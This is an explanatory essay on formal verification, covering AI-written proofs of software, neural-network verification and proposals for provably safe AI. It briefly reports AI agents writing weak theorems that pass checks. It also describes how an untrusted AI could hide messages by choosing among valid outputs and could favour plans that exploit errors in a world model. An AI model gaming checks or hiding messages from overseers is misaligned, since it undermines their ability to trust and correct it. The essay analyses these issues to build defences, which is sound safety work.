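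The property is also much weaker than seL4's, which should make the proof shorter. Claude had little reason to be brief, since nobody was going to read the proof, and AI-written proofs can be far longer than necessary, as the first proof of the Riemann hypothesis was. The total number of lines in the Anthropic project is also uncertain. *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) says Claude wrote "a billion lines" of Rocq for it, more than five times the figure in other reports.

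### Programs that never crash and are still wrong

A theorem about a fuzz test rules out wrong answers only if the test contains an assertion that would catch them. A program that exits immediately without reading its input satisfies the no-crash theorem, and so does an XML reader that rejects every document.

Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) is about logic bugs, which are violations of the rules a program is supposed to follow, such as letting one customer read another's orders. Logic bugs rarely cause the failures that automated tools look for, because the program keeps running normally but gives the wrong result.

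Compression is a good example of how much the choice of property matters. A compression library has to make data smaller, recover the original data, and use a format that other programs can read. The table compares three possible theorems about such a library.

| Version of the library | It never crashes | Decompressing compressed data returns the original | It follows the published format |
|---|---|---|---|
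| Correct | yes | yes | yes |
| Copies the data unchanged in both directions | yes | yes | no |
| Refuses to decompress anything | yes | no | no |

The middle theorem is the main result of lean-zip, a compression library that Kim Morrison, one of Lean's developers, had AI write and prove in Lean. The library is a new implementation, so the theorem does not apply to the C library zlib. Running lean-zip also means trusting Lean's compiler and runtime, and a 156-byte file given to lean-zip exposed a bug in that runtime. A proof about the compiled program would have had to cover the runtime as well, because the runtime's instructions run as part of the program.

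Claude also proved functional correctness, the theorem in the last column, for an existing program. According to OpenNET, Claude showed that the zlib code in the Linux kernel meets RFC 1950, the standard that defines the zlib format. This result comes much closer to what the seL4 team proved. Nobody had to write the requirements from scratch because, as in cryptography, a standards body had already published them.

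### An interpreter for a language without a definition

Python has a reference manual but no precise definition, so in practice CPython, the standard interpreter, determines how the language behaves. Anthropic and Theorem had Claude write a Rust interpreter for part of Python and prove with Verus that it matches a formal description of CPython's behavior.

To check that description, the researchers ran more than 1.7 million randomly generated Python programs on both interpreters, and the results agreed for 99.95% of them. Roughly 850 programs gave different results, which OpenNET describes as known edge cases. The proof covers every program in the chosen part of Python, but the evidence that the description matches Python's actual behavior comes from testing.

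In *Formalizing CPython*, Andrews and Zhang (2026) tried to prove properties of CPython itself. Claude Opus 5.5 translated its functions into Lean line by line, including details such as how large numbers wrap around. Each translation had to match the real function on at least 50,000 difficult inputs before an agent proved anything about it. The project produced 613,318 lines of Lean and 418 bug reports. About 55 of the bugs can crash Python or corrupt its memory.

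In the first attempt, the agents had to copy every function and prove at least one fact about each. They did so with valid proofs, but fewer than half of the functions checked in a review passed. One typical theorem was that if a function returns a number, the number is at least zero. A function that always crashes also satisfies this theorem, because it never returns anything.

The reviewer, another AI agent, now checks whether a broken version of the function could satisfy each theorem. Andrews and Zhang considered three broken versions of the function that counts the numbers in a range: one always crashes, one returns 0 for very large numbers, and one is off by one when counting down. All three satisfy the weak theorem, but none satisfies the theorem that the function always returns the right count.

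Applying this standard took several rounds of review. In one large file, the reviewer accepted none of the 142 functions at first, and 135 after five reviews. The number accepted sometimes fell because the reviewer found that an accepted theorem was wrong about real Python and removed everything that depended on it. By 9 November the reviewer had accepted 4,071 functions, which Andrews and Zhang put at 16% of CPython.

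A strong, valid theorem can also be wrong about the real program if the Lean copy differs from it. The Lean copy of Python's fast JSON encoder assumed that requests for memory always succeed, but on a real computer they can fail. The researchers therefore also test every accepted statement against the real Python.

### Moving to Intel-compatible processors

A week after Anthropic's announcement, two security companies, Zellic and V12, published a proof about a Linux program running on x86, the kind of processor in most PCs and servers. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, calls it the first published proof to follow such a program from start to finish when the program includes glibc, the usual C library on Linux. The project had begun only in mid-September.

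Before even a simple C program's own code begins, glibc has to prepare memory and choose the fastest version of various routines for the processor. Leip reports that this setup uses about ten times as many different instructions as it does with musl, the smaller C library that Anthropic and Theorem used on RISC-V. The engineers had to prove things about this setup before they could prove anything about the program itself.

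One of the routines it calls is strcmp, which compares two pieces of text.

| | musl on RISC-V | glibc on the x86 processor that Zellic used |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions in strcmp | 14 | 316 |
| Jumps | 4 | 45 |
| Places where the routine can return | 1 | 12 |

Under the theorem, every run that reaches the program's own code ends in a specified way. The program may crash or get stuck before that point, but the theorem limits what it can do until then, such as what it can print. The theorem assumes one particular model of processor, a Linux kernel that never refuses certain requests for memory, and no interference from outside the program.

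Zellic's result covers only a few programs, whereas Anthropic's covers 123 libraries, but it shows that proofs of this kind don't depend on the simplicity of RISC-V. Both companies' models cover only single-threaded programs with all their code in one file, which excludes most of the software on an ordinary PC.

### A proved design and a faulty program

Category Labs started from a design rather than finished code. The computers that run Monad agree on the order of transactions first and carry them out slightly later. When they accept a transaction from Alice, they have only her balance from three blocks (batches of transactions) ago, and she may have spent the money since. If an accepted transaction cannot pay its fee, the whole chain can halt, so Monad reserves 10 units of its currency in each account for fees, with some exceptions.

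In July 2025 the company's engineers spent four person-weeks proving in Rocq that every accepted transaction can be paid for. The work exposed a mistake in the design, which checked only the sender's balance. A transaction from Bob could run code that emptied Alice's account, and Alice's next transaction would then fail.

The programmers wrote the C++ code after this proof was finished, and still made a mistake. A colleague had just changed what reading an account's balance meant, and the new code didn't allow for this. Under certain timings, a transaction could not pay its fee, and one computer on Monad's test network crashed. The proof remained valid because it was about the Rocq model, not the C++ code. Category Labs later proved that the C++ function is equivalent to the model, and says attempting this earlier would have exposed the bug.

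The company also tested whether AI could have found the bug without a proof. Claude Opus 4.8 missed it in repeated trials when given the faulty code and a description of the design. When given the formal specification of the function, it first sketched a mistaken proof, but found the bug when asked to look for a counterexample. Newer models found another bug in ordinary reviews, where older ones had needed a proof. Category Labs says that these few trials on a few bugs can't support definite conclusions.

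Agents can often write a proof with little supervision, but in Category Labs' experience it may take them days, while looking for counterexamples is much quicker. A specification may therefore be useful long before anyone has a proof.

The result still has gaps. The proof assumes seven facts about how Monad carries out transactions, and nobody has yet verified the Rust code that decides which transactions to accept. The engineers also missed some properties worth proving until after problems appeared. An internal review found that Monad was cancelling some transactions unnecessarily. This didn't violate the theorem about fees, and the engineers worked out only afterwards which theorem would have ruled it out.

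### Cost, coverage and review

EconoTimes reports that the Anthropic project took a few weeks. Comparing that with the 22.7 person-years spent on seL4 and its proof exaggerates the change, because the few weeks are calendar time, not labour, and leave out the price of running the AI. The seL4 team also proved much more about its program. Category Labs offers a better comparison because the task is the same. It guesses that AI could now do over 95% of the proof about fees, reducing the labour from four person-weeks to less than one, but nobody has repeated the work to check.

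The Anthropic project also largely avoided the quadratic growth seen in seL4, because its basic property is the same for all code. The 180 million lines are spread across 239 separate results about fairly small programs. These results show that AI can verify a large amount of existing software, which nobody had done before, but not that it can prove the correctness of a single, tightly connected system of a million lines.

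How much people still have to review depends on the property. To trust the no-crash theorems, a person has to review one general statement, one model of the machine and 239 short tests. The tests already existed, and most are easy to understand.

Functional correctness requires far more review, because each part of a program does something different. Security properties can require a lot of review too. The proofs about Signal by Chaudhuri and colleagues have 26,000 trusted lines. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) points out that these proofs cover a test program for one-to-one messaging rather than the whole library.

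AI can also help with reviewing, as it did for CPython, but it isn't yet a reliable substitute for human reviewers. Tolmach and Klaus cite a study of AI-written specifications for Verus, some of which accepted wrong outputs or rejected correct ones. AI judges missed a quarter of these failures. In another test, AI-written models of real systems almost never had syntax errors, but scored only about 46% for agreement with the actual code.

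## Proving properties of neural networks

A person or an AI wrote every line of seL4, zlib and CPython for a purpose, and a proof can use that purpose. Most of a neural network's behaviour comes instead from numbers set by training.

The code that runs a trained network is short. It takes a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image, and passes it through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the list by a table of weights, adds some constants and applies a simple function to every result. A common choice is ReLU(x), which returns x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. If V is the list, W the weights and B the constants, each layer computes

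new V = ReLU(W × V + B)

An engineer could prove that the code computes this formula correctly, but the proof would hold even if the weights were random. Whether the network recognises stop signs depends on the weights, which training sets through many small adjustments that improve the network's answers on examples. A large language model has billions of weights.

The seL4 team could find invariants because the kernel's designers had reasons for its data structures. Nobody chose a purpose for each unit of a trained network (one of the values a layer computes) or stated a condition that every layer must preserve. Researchers therefore mostly treat the network as one very large formula. Neural-network verification means proving that the formula's output stays within specified limits for every input in a given set.

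### Robustness and collision avoidance

The property researchers most often try to prove is that small changes to an input don't change the answer. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, define a network as δ-locally robust at an input x if it gives the same answer for every input x′ that differs from x by at most δ in each number:

if |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ δ for every i, then answer(x′) = answer(x)

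Even a tiny δ covers many inputs. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels contains 3,072 numbers. If each can stay the same or move up or down by one brightness level, there are up to 3^3072 images, or about 10^1465. They would all look the same to a person, so if the network classifies two of them differently, at least one answer is wrong.

Local robustness is convenient because it doesn't require a definition of what a cat looks like. This also makes it a weak property, since a network that labels every image "cat" is robust at every input.

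Collision avoidance allows more ambitious properties. ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. One version looked up its advice in a table of more than 2 GB, a lot for certified aircraft hardware, so researchers tried replacing the table with 45 small networks totaling less than 3 MB. Each network takes five numbers describing the positions, directions and speeds of two aircraft and scores five instructions: "clear of conflict", and a weak or strong turn to either side.

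For 42 of the networks, Katz and colleagues proved that in certain situations with another aircraft directly ahead, the network never outputs "clear of conflict". They also found an input for which one network gave different advice from the original table, which its developers could correct by retraining. They then checked whether "clear of conflict" never gets the worst score when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. This property failed for 35 networks, but the failures turned out to be acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, so the mistake was in the specification.

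### Bounding the output

A network with only two units shows why such proofs are difficult. Its input x lies between −1 and 1, both units compute ReLU(x), and the output is the difference between them:

y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x)

The output y is always 0. Interval arithmetic takes the least computation to bound it, because it records only the smallest and largest possible value of each unit. ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 1, so y must lie between 0 − 1 = −1 and 1 − 0 = 1. This range is far too wide because it allows one unit to be 1 while the other is 0, even though both have the same input.

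Linear bounds preserve some of the dependence between the units. For x between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) is at most (x + 1)/2 and at least ax, for any slope a from 0 to 1. So y is at most (x + 1)/2 − ax. With a = 0, this upper bound can be as large as 1. With a = 1/2, the terms in x cancel and the bound is 1/2. By the same argument, y is at least −1/2.

Splitting the problem at x = 0 gives the exact answer. If x is negative or zero, both units are 0, so y = 0. If x is positive, both units equal x, so y = x − x = 0. The second case also requires tracking both units as linear expressions in x, because interval arithmetic would still treat them as unrelated numbers between 0 and 1.

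| Method | Range found for y |
|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | −1 to 1 |
| Linear bounds with a = 0 | −1 to 1 |
| Linear bounds with a = 1/2 | −1/2 to 1/2 |
| Splitting at x = 0, intervals only | −1 to 1 |
| Splitting at x = 0, linear expressions | 0 |

Bound propagation applies this idea to a whole network by carrying linear bounds from layer to layer. A unit whose input is certainly positive or certainly negative adds no error. An undecided unit, whose input could be either, loosens the bounds, and later layers can magnify the error.

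If the final bounds aren't tight enough to prove the property, a verifier can use branch-and-bound. It picks an undecided unit and splits the problem into two parts, one where the unit's input is positive and one where it is negative. It then computes new bounds for each part, discards any part where they prove the property, and splits the others again. For networks with few inputs, it can split the range of an input instead. Most verifiers also search for a counterexample, since a single one disproves the property.

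With n undecided units there may be 2^n cases. The ACAS Xu networks have 300 units each, so the maximum is about 2 × 10^90. In practice the number is far smaller, because deciding one unit often decides others. The two units in the example always switch together, so they produce two cases instead of four. Katz and colleagues found that splitting on about 10% of the units often decided all the rest.

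### Why no method is always fast

Katz and colleagues also proved that the general problem is NP-complete, which means it is as hard as a large family of puzzles that nobody knows how to solve quickly in every case. One of these is 3-SAT, where the task is to choose "true" or "false" for each variable so that every clause in a list, such as "a or b or not c", is true.

A network can represent the puzzle directly. With 1 for true and 0 for false, this clause becomes

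1 − ReLU(1 − (a + b + (1 − c)))

If none of the three parts is true, the sum in the inner brackets is 0 and the expression is 1 − 1 = 0. If one or more are true, the sum is at least 1, the ReLU returns 0 and the expression is 1. The network adds up these values for all the clauses, so in a puzzle with 50 clauses, its output can reach 50 only if some choice makes every clause true. A few extra units force each input to be close to 0 or 1. A method that could quickly find the limits of any network's output would therefore solve any such puzzle quickly.

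Unlike the problems covered by Rice's theorem, this one can always be solved by trying every case. The result also concerns only the worst case. VNN-COMP 2026, an annual competition for network verifiers, included 100 of these puzzles written as networks, with up to 100 variables each. Four tools solved all of them.

### What verifiers can handle in 2026

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), reports that the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94%. The tool proved the property in 1,982 cases and found a counterexample in 1,182. Like the other leading tools, it runs bound propagation and branch-and-bound on graphics processors, and it searches automatically for the best slopes, like a = 1/2 in the example.

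Progress on ACAS Xu has been rapid. In 2017 Katz and colleagues proved one of the properties for 41 of 45 networks, taking an average of 2.7 hours per network, and ran out of time on the other four. In 2026 three tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems, with a limit of 116 seconds per problem.

The table shows α,β-CROWN's results on some of the other sets. "Solved" includes counterexamples.

| Networks | Learned numbers | Allowed change to the input | Solved |
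|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | Rewording, as a region of numbers | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| Indoor object recognition | 0.5–7.4 million | Tiny camera movements | 99 of 100 |
| Image classifiers, 100 categories | 2.5–3.8 million | Small changes to pixels | 160 of 200 |
| VGGNet16, a large image classifier | 138 million | From one pixel to all 150,528 | 18 of 18 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | One brightness level per pixel | 123 of 200 |

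The number of parameters in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to prove things about it. The transformers have about 2,000 times fewer parameters than VGGNet16, but their structure is harder to bound. The problem sets also differ in difficulty because the people who proposed the transformer problems and the 100-category problems had removed those that a simple method could already prove.

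The overall figure of 94% also depends heavily on the sentence classifiers, which account for nearly a third of the problems. These networks decide, for example, whether a user is asking if they are talking to a robot. A language model first turns each sentence into 30 numbers, and the proof covers only the small classifier that reads those numbers. The region in each problem contains the numbers for several rewordings of one sentence. In 662 of the 1,080 problems, the property was false because some point in the region changed the classifier's answer.

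Some of the stated changes are very small. In the object-recognition set, a typical camera movement is a hundredth of a millimetre. A proof for such a movement is sound, but a robot's camera moves much further between two frames.

Researchers can train networks to be easier to verify, but this makes them less accurate. One network in the competition, trained to tolerate pixel changes of up to 2/255, labels 84% of its test images correctly. For 66% of the test images, α,β-CROWN can also prove that the correct label stays the same under any such change. A network trained to tolerate changes of up to 8/255 labels 57% correctly, and α,β-CROWN can prove robustness for 35%. Better proof methods would not correct the second network's labels for the other 43% of images.

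### Checking the verifiers

Most network verifiers report that a property holds without producing a proof that a small checker could examine, so users have to trust a large, highly optimised program. Ladner and colleagues found that NeuralSAT, one of the top four tools, gave 94 answers that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample. α,β-CROWN gave one such answer, in a set of problems whose designers had hidden counterexamples where ordinary searches would miss them.

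The transformer problems can't expose such errors, because they exclude cases with known counterexamples. One tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 problems, while no other tool reported more than 123. ACT may be better at transformers, but it gave ten incorrect answers on other problem sets, so its result needs an independent check.

The competition's organisers eventually want to require tools to produce proofs that a separate program can check. One verifier, Marabou, already produces such proofs, and Desmartin, Isac and colleagues built an independent checker for them. They hope the checker will also make it easier to use network verifiers inside proof assistants.

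Neural network verification also has a model gap. Many verifiers treat a network's arithmetic as exact, but computers round the result of each calculation, and the rounding can depend on the order of the additions. An answer very close to a boundary may therefore differ between the proof and the running network. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) accounts for rounding by applying verifiers for ordinary C programs to networks written in C. Its largest networks have 170,000 learned numbers.

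### Transformers and language models

Language models are transformers, which contain a step called attention that computes how much each word affects the others. Linear bounds stay linear through an ordinary layer because the network multiplies uncertain values only by fixed weights, but attention multiplies two uncertain values by each other, so the bounds do not stay linear.

Suppose two values q and k both lie between 0 and 1. Their product is never more than q and never more than k, so either could serve as a linear upper bound. If q = 1 and k = 0.1, the product is 0.1, so the bound k is exact and the bound q is ten times too high. If the values are swapped, q is the better bound. The smaller of q and k would always be at least as good as either, but it isn't a linear function of q and k.

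In *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026), Liu, Zhang and Zhao solve this by rewriting the combined bound using ReLU. The smaller of q and k equals q − ReLU(q − k), so existing techniques for bounding ReLU apply to attention. They tested the method on ten small models that classify text as positive or negative, and for most tasks it gave tighter results than the leading earlier method, though it took longer. They still describe transformer verification as "at a very early stage". *Vertex-Softmax* (2026) deals with another part of attention, the softmax function, which turns these products into weights that add up to 1.

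The largest language model in this line of work is GPT-2, which dates from 2019 and has 124 million learned numbers. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tests whether GPT-2's prediction of the next token (a word or part of a word) stays the same when the numbers that represent the input change by up to 0.002. The method certified 20 of 50 samples. It multiplies its error estimates by a safety factor of 2, chosen because a factor of 1.5 had produced some false certificates. The larger factor produced no known errors in 450 tests, but those tests don't prove that the certificates are always correct.

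The property is also far from what people want from a language model. A change of 0.002 is probably too small to turn any word into another, so the certificate wouldn't cover even replacing a word with a synonym. And it concerns only one token, but an answer may contain hundreds, each depending on those before it.

### Shorter proofs from understanding the network

None of these methods uses knowledge of how the network reaches its answers. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to gain that knowledge by reverse-engineering the network's weights into an algorithm that people can understand. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) uses this kind of understanding to prove how often a network is right over all possible inputs.

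Researchers trained 151 very small transformers to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each has one layer and about 8,300 weights, and on average they are right 99.92% of the time. They all work in much the same way. The network gives more attention to larger numbers, then copies the number that received the most. A number typically gets about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, and over 200,000 times as much as the number ten below it.

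Each proof has two parts. The first is a general argument that a certain calculation gives a lower bound on the accuracy of any network of this type. The second is that calculation, carried out on one network's weights. The length of the proof is roughly the number of arithmetic operations in the calculation.

| Proof | Approximate operations | Guaranteed accuracy (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Run the network on every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
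| "Cubic" proof, using part of the explanation | 34 million | 95.31% |
| "Sub-cubic" proof, using all of it | 2 million | 70.2% |

The longest proof treats the network as a black box and runs it on all 64^4 (about 17 million) inputs. The cubic proof uses the fact that attention takes a weighted average. Suppose the input is 12, 50, 31, 40. If the network answers 50 for both 12, 50, 12, 40 and 31, 50, 31, 40, it must also answer 50 here, because a mixture of 12 and 31 can't interfere more than the worse of the two would alone. The calculation therefore needs to cover only inputs with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. It also uses the worst-case order, which weakens the result only slightly because order hardly affects these networks.

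The sub-cubic proof removes most of the remaining cases by treating numbers well below the largest as a group. These numbers get almost no attention, so the proof can assume that each does as much damage as the worst of them. This lowers the guarantee, because the worst small number for one part of the network needn't be the worst for another. The proof also relies on an algebraic trick that separates the average of a quantity from its variation. Without that trick, a proof of about the same length guarantees only 34.9%.

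Understanding a mechanism shortens a proof because it shows which differences between inputs don't matter. Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies, and the shorter proofs generally relied on more of the explanation. Among proofs of the same type, the guarantees were stronger for networks that fitted the explanation more closely. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore describes compact proofs as a way to grade explanations found by other means. A good explanation should give a strong guarantee from a short proof. Wu and colleagues (2024) and Jaburi and colleagues (2025) later used the same approach.

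The main obstacle is the part of the network that the explanation leaves out. In these transformers, a product of several tables of weights determines attention. One simple pattern, about 620 times as strong as the next, accounts for almost all of that product, so replacing the product with this pattern causes little error. To save more computation, the researchers tried simplifying each table separately before multiplying. Each simplification left out only a little, but they had to assume that the omitted parts combined in the worst possible way. The resulting error bound was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the accuracy guarantee worthless.

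This happened in a single-layer network. Gross and colleagues suspect that larger networks often have no short explanation for why small errors don't build up across their layers. If so, a short proof of this kind may not exist.

### Statistical guarantees and heuristic arguments

One response is to accept a guarantee weaker than proof. If a model gives no harmful answer to 3 million randomly chosen prompts, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate on such prompts is below one in a million. This calculation doesn't depend on the size of the network. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) pursues probabilistic guarantees for language models. Two tools in VNN-COMP also include a statistical method for networks too large for their exact methods.

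Such a guarantee covers only prompts chosen in the same way as the tested ones, and an attacker doesn't choose prompts at random. A failure rate of one in a million would also mean a thousand failures a day for a service that answers a billion prompts a day. A small example of what sampling can miss comes from VNN-COMP, where a tool called SobolBox treats a property as proved if a thorough search finds no violation. On 21 problems about image generators, it gave 19 correct answers, and the organisers penalised it for the other two.

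Christiano and colleagues proposed heuristic arguments in 2022 as a middle way between sampling and proof. The method is to calculate an estimate from the network's structure, presuming that quantities are independent until somebody points out a connection. Suppose 100 small errors could each be +1 or −1. A proof has to allow for a total of 100, but if the errors are independent, the total is typically about 10. A heuristic argument would use 10 and be revised if someone found a reason why the errors tend to have the same sign. This could avoid the worst-case assumptions that made the short proofs useless, but the estimate might be wrong if everyone had missed a connection.

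Researchers at the Alignment Research Center, which also funded the work on compact proofs, have succeeded at this in a simple setting. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) shows, in theory and in experiments, that a calculation without any samples can estimate a network's average output with much less computation than running it on random inputs. The approach might eventually help most with rare failures, which random samples hardly ever include. But these networks are untrained, with random weights, so it is reasonable to presume independence. Training makes weights depend on one another, and a useful argument about a trained network would have to find the important dependencies.

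### What better AI provers could change

AI can already write competitive network verifiers. The runner-up in VNN-COMP, vibecheck, solved 3,108 problems in the main track without penalty. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, and it beat tools that university groups had spent several years developing.

AI could also prove that verifiers are correct, or connect them to proof assistants. Daggitt (2026) warns in slides that just writing a network down in a proof assistant may crash the proof assistant, since even small networks can have tens of millions of learned numbers. PyTorch, a popular system for building networks, has more than 3,500 types of operation, and a complete translation into a proof assistant would have to define each of them. These obstacles are mostly incidental, and AI has dealt with similar ones in ordinary software.

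AI may be most valuable here for finding explanations of how networks work. People worked out how Gross's transformers find the largest number, but no team could do the same by hand for a network with billions of weights. An AI that found mechanisms in a large network could turn each into a proof, and the strength of the guarantee would show how good the explanation was. Nobody has yet done this for a language model, and the method would still fail wherever the unexplained parts of a network affect its output too much.

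Many of the networks in VNN-COMP have real counterexamples to the properties being checked. A better prover can't fix this, and the only remedy is to change the network. Verification also remains NP-complete, though verifiers have solved most of the problems they were given.

The specification gap is wider for networks than for ordinary software, because people train networks largely for tasks they can't define precisely. ACAS Xu could be compared with a table, and "the largest of four numbers" is a complete specification, but no comparable formula defines a harmful answer or an honest one. Some plans for provably safe AI therefore call for checking a network's proposed actions against a mathematical model of the world, rather than proving much about the network itself.

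## Proposals to make AI systems provably safe, and the objections

A proof can limit what an AI system does even if nobody can prove anything useful about its neural network. The most modest proposals are to verify the ordinary software that trains, runs and confines a model. More ambitious ones would require a proof about each program or plan the model produces. The most ambitious would require a proof that the AI's actions stay within acceptable limits in the outside world.

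### The software around a model

A language model runs on ordinary software. The operating system divides the machine's memory, a sandbox limits which files and websites the model's agents can reach, and other programs train the model and deliver its answers. All of this is code written by people or AI, so engineers can verify it with the methods that worked for seL4.

Galois' *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* proposes proving the correctness of critical components such as memory isolation, access control and cryptographic boundaries, including those in AI infrastructure. It responded to news that Mozilla had used Claude Mythos and other models to fix 423 security bugs in Firefox in a month, more than in the previous 15 months combined. An attacker with similar models needs to find only one such bug. Ammann's *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (2026) also proposes verifying proof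 checkers and the software used to train, test and run models.

These proofs don't cover what an agent does with the access it has. Suppose a company lets an agent order parts but not see the payroll. A proof about access control can guarantee that the agent never reads a salary, but not that it orders the right parts or avoids fraudulent suppliers.

The specification also needs care, even when it sounds obvious. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) calls it "quite easy" to specify that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials, but a thief who logs in with a stolen password would not violate that specification.

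### Proofs attached to a model's outputs

In proof-carrying code, which George Necula proposed in a 1998 thesis, a program arrives with a proof that it meets the recipient's specification. The recipient's computer checks the proof before running the program, so the recipient doesn't have to trust whoever wrote it. The program could therefore come from an AI whose goals nobody understands. Tegmark and Omohundro propose that AI discover the algorithm, write the code and prove it correct, while people keep control of the specification with AI's help.

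*Asking the Right Question* (Miranda, 2026) presents this division of labour as a form of scalable oversight, the supervision of AI work that is too long or difficult for people to check directly. Miranda's colleagues worried that models produce text faster than anyone can read it, and that students were becoming confident of results they couldn't explain. With a formal proof, a person needs to understand only the statement, the definitions and the assumptions. Miranda's example is Fermat's Last Theorem, which has a short statement and a proof that most people could never audit.

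Fermat's Last Theorem is an unusually favourable example. seL4's specification is more than half as long as its code, so reading it instead of the code saves much less work. Miranda also sees no reason in principle why people couldn't formalise even love, but doesn't try to define it. The essay's more cautious point is that people may always have to decide what to ask for.

An output can meet its specification and still carry a hidden message. If 1,024 different plans satisfy the specification, an AI can convey 10 bits of information by choosing one of them (2^10 = 1,024), and the checker will accept any of them. Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* suggests also requiring a proof that the answer is the only correct one. The AI can then only give that answer or decline, which conveys at most one bit. Few programming tasks have a single answer, since renaming a variable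 produces a different program. Where uniqueness is impractical, Ammann would limit how much information the choice can carry.

Some useful outputs, such as a translation or a diagnosis, come straight from a network and have no program to verify. Tegmark and Omohundro would mostly replace networks with ordinary code before deployment. They argue that networks excel at learning algorithms, but that ordinary code could run a learned algorithm just as efficiently. An AI could write that code, or interpretability tools could extract it from the trained network. Their proposal assumes that the network's knowledge can be written as code that people or provers can handle. Researchers have found explanations of this kind for tiny networks that pick the largest of four numbers, but not for a whole language model.

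### A world model, a specification and a verifier

Many harms happen only after an output leaves the computer. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a three-part scheme to address them. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier shows, relative to the world model, that the AI or its output meets the specification.

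The guarantee can be a proof that no violation ever happens, a proven upper limit on the probability of one, or an estimate of that limit that becomes reliable with enough computing time. The other two parts can also vary in quality. A world model might be a trained simulator that nobody can inspect, a set of causal models that experts have audited, or a model proved to be a sound simplification of the laws of physics. Dalrymple and colleagues don't consider the simulator good enough.

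One of their examples is an AI that screens DNA before a laboratory makes it. The specification rejects sequences that could help produce pathogens or toxins, and the world model relates molecular structure to disease. Suppose an AI agent designs a sequence for a new medicine and asks a synthesis machine to make it. The table shows how that request is handled.

| Step | What has to be right without proof |
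|---|---|
| People define "harmful" and choose a limit on the risk | The definition covers the harms they care about |
| Researchers model how DNA can cause disease | The model leaves out no route to harm |
| They add measurements, such as which proteins occur on human cells | The measurements are accurate and cover everyone at risk |
| The agent submits its sequence with a proof that the risk is below the limit | Nothing |
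| A checker accepts the proof | The checker and its computer work correctly |
| The machine makes the DNA | It makes exactly that sequence, and nobody has tampered with it |
| The customer uses the DNA | The model allowed for that use |

Nobody has to trust the agent, which is the main attraction of the scheme. The trust moves to people's definitions, measurements and machines.

Dalrymple and colleagues add a monitor that compares what happens with what the world model predicted. If the two diverge, a simpler backup system takes over. This works better for a power grid than for a DNA laboratory, because switching to a backup can't undo the spread of a virus.

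They also show how to allow for mistakes in the world model. Suppose the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and a plan provably meets the specification in the model for n steps. Then it meets the specification in the real world with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)^n

| Chance of a model error per step | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 90.5% | 36.8% | Under 0.01% |
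| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.99% | 99.9% | 99.0% |

Guarantees over short periods are therefore much easier to obtain. But no proof can supply ε, so people have to estimate it from observations. The estimate also has to hold for the plans this AI proposes. An AI that searches for plans that look good in the model may favour exactly those for which the model is inaccurate.

### The argument that only proof will do

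Tegmark and Omohundro claim that proof is the only way to be sure of controlling a highly capable AI. They begin with Gödel's completeness theorem, by which anything true in every model of a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. Because computers have a finite number of states, Tegmark and Omohundro conclude that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it. A powerful AI may find it. They consider other evidence of safety inadequate because an adversary can fake evidence but can't prove a false statement.

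The first step is correct for a finite, completely described system, since a list of every case would count as a proof. But the theorem doesn't limit the length of the proof, and most software has far too many cases to list. A safe system may have a proof that nobody will ever find, so failing to find one doesn't show that the system is dangerous. A proof also covers only what the axioms describe. If the axioms for a drone leave out ice on its rotors, the drone can have a valid proof of safety and still crash.

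Their remedy is hardware that won't act without a proof. In their example, terrorists want to use AI to design and release a virus. The design program would withhold any molecule it couldn't prove safe, data-centre chips would not run uncertified programs, the synthesis machine would reject the order, and the drones would not fly. Each check needs its own formal definition of safety, and makers of powerful hardware everywhere would have to build the checks in.

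### Objections about the physical world

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, criticises both papers. Dickson accepts that formal verification works for software, citing the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a verification tool to check the lander's programs for internal errors, but had no proof that it would land safely. Mars missions have failed about half the time, and one analysis attributes about 20% of the failure risk to software. Perfect software would therefore reduce a 50% failure rate only to about 40%.

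Ammann replies that a world model can be accurate without being exact. For example, a model can correctly place a temperature below 50 degrees without being able to predict the temperature itself. A model that allows everything that can happen, and possibly more, is called a sound overapproximation. Dalrymple and colleagues would model people the same way, by checking the specification against a whole set of possible behaviours instead of predicting one.

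It is hard to make such a model both sound and useful. Suppose a self-driving car has to avoid everywhere a pedestrian could be two seconds from now. If the model assumes that people move at up to 3 metres per second, the car must keep out of a circle with a radius of 6 metres. People can run faster than that, and a limit of 13 metres per second would cover the fastest sprinters, but the radius would grow to 26 metres and the car could hardly use a city street. A commenter on Ammann's post called it "risible" to claim that useful models of this kind are feasible, and added that a real guarantee would make monitoring pointless. The second criticism is weaker, because the guarantee holds only if the model is right, and the monitor checks whether it is.

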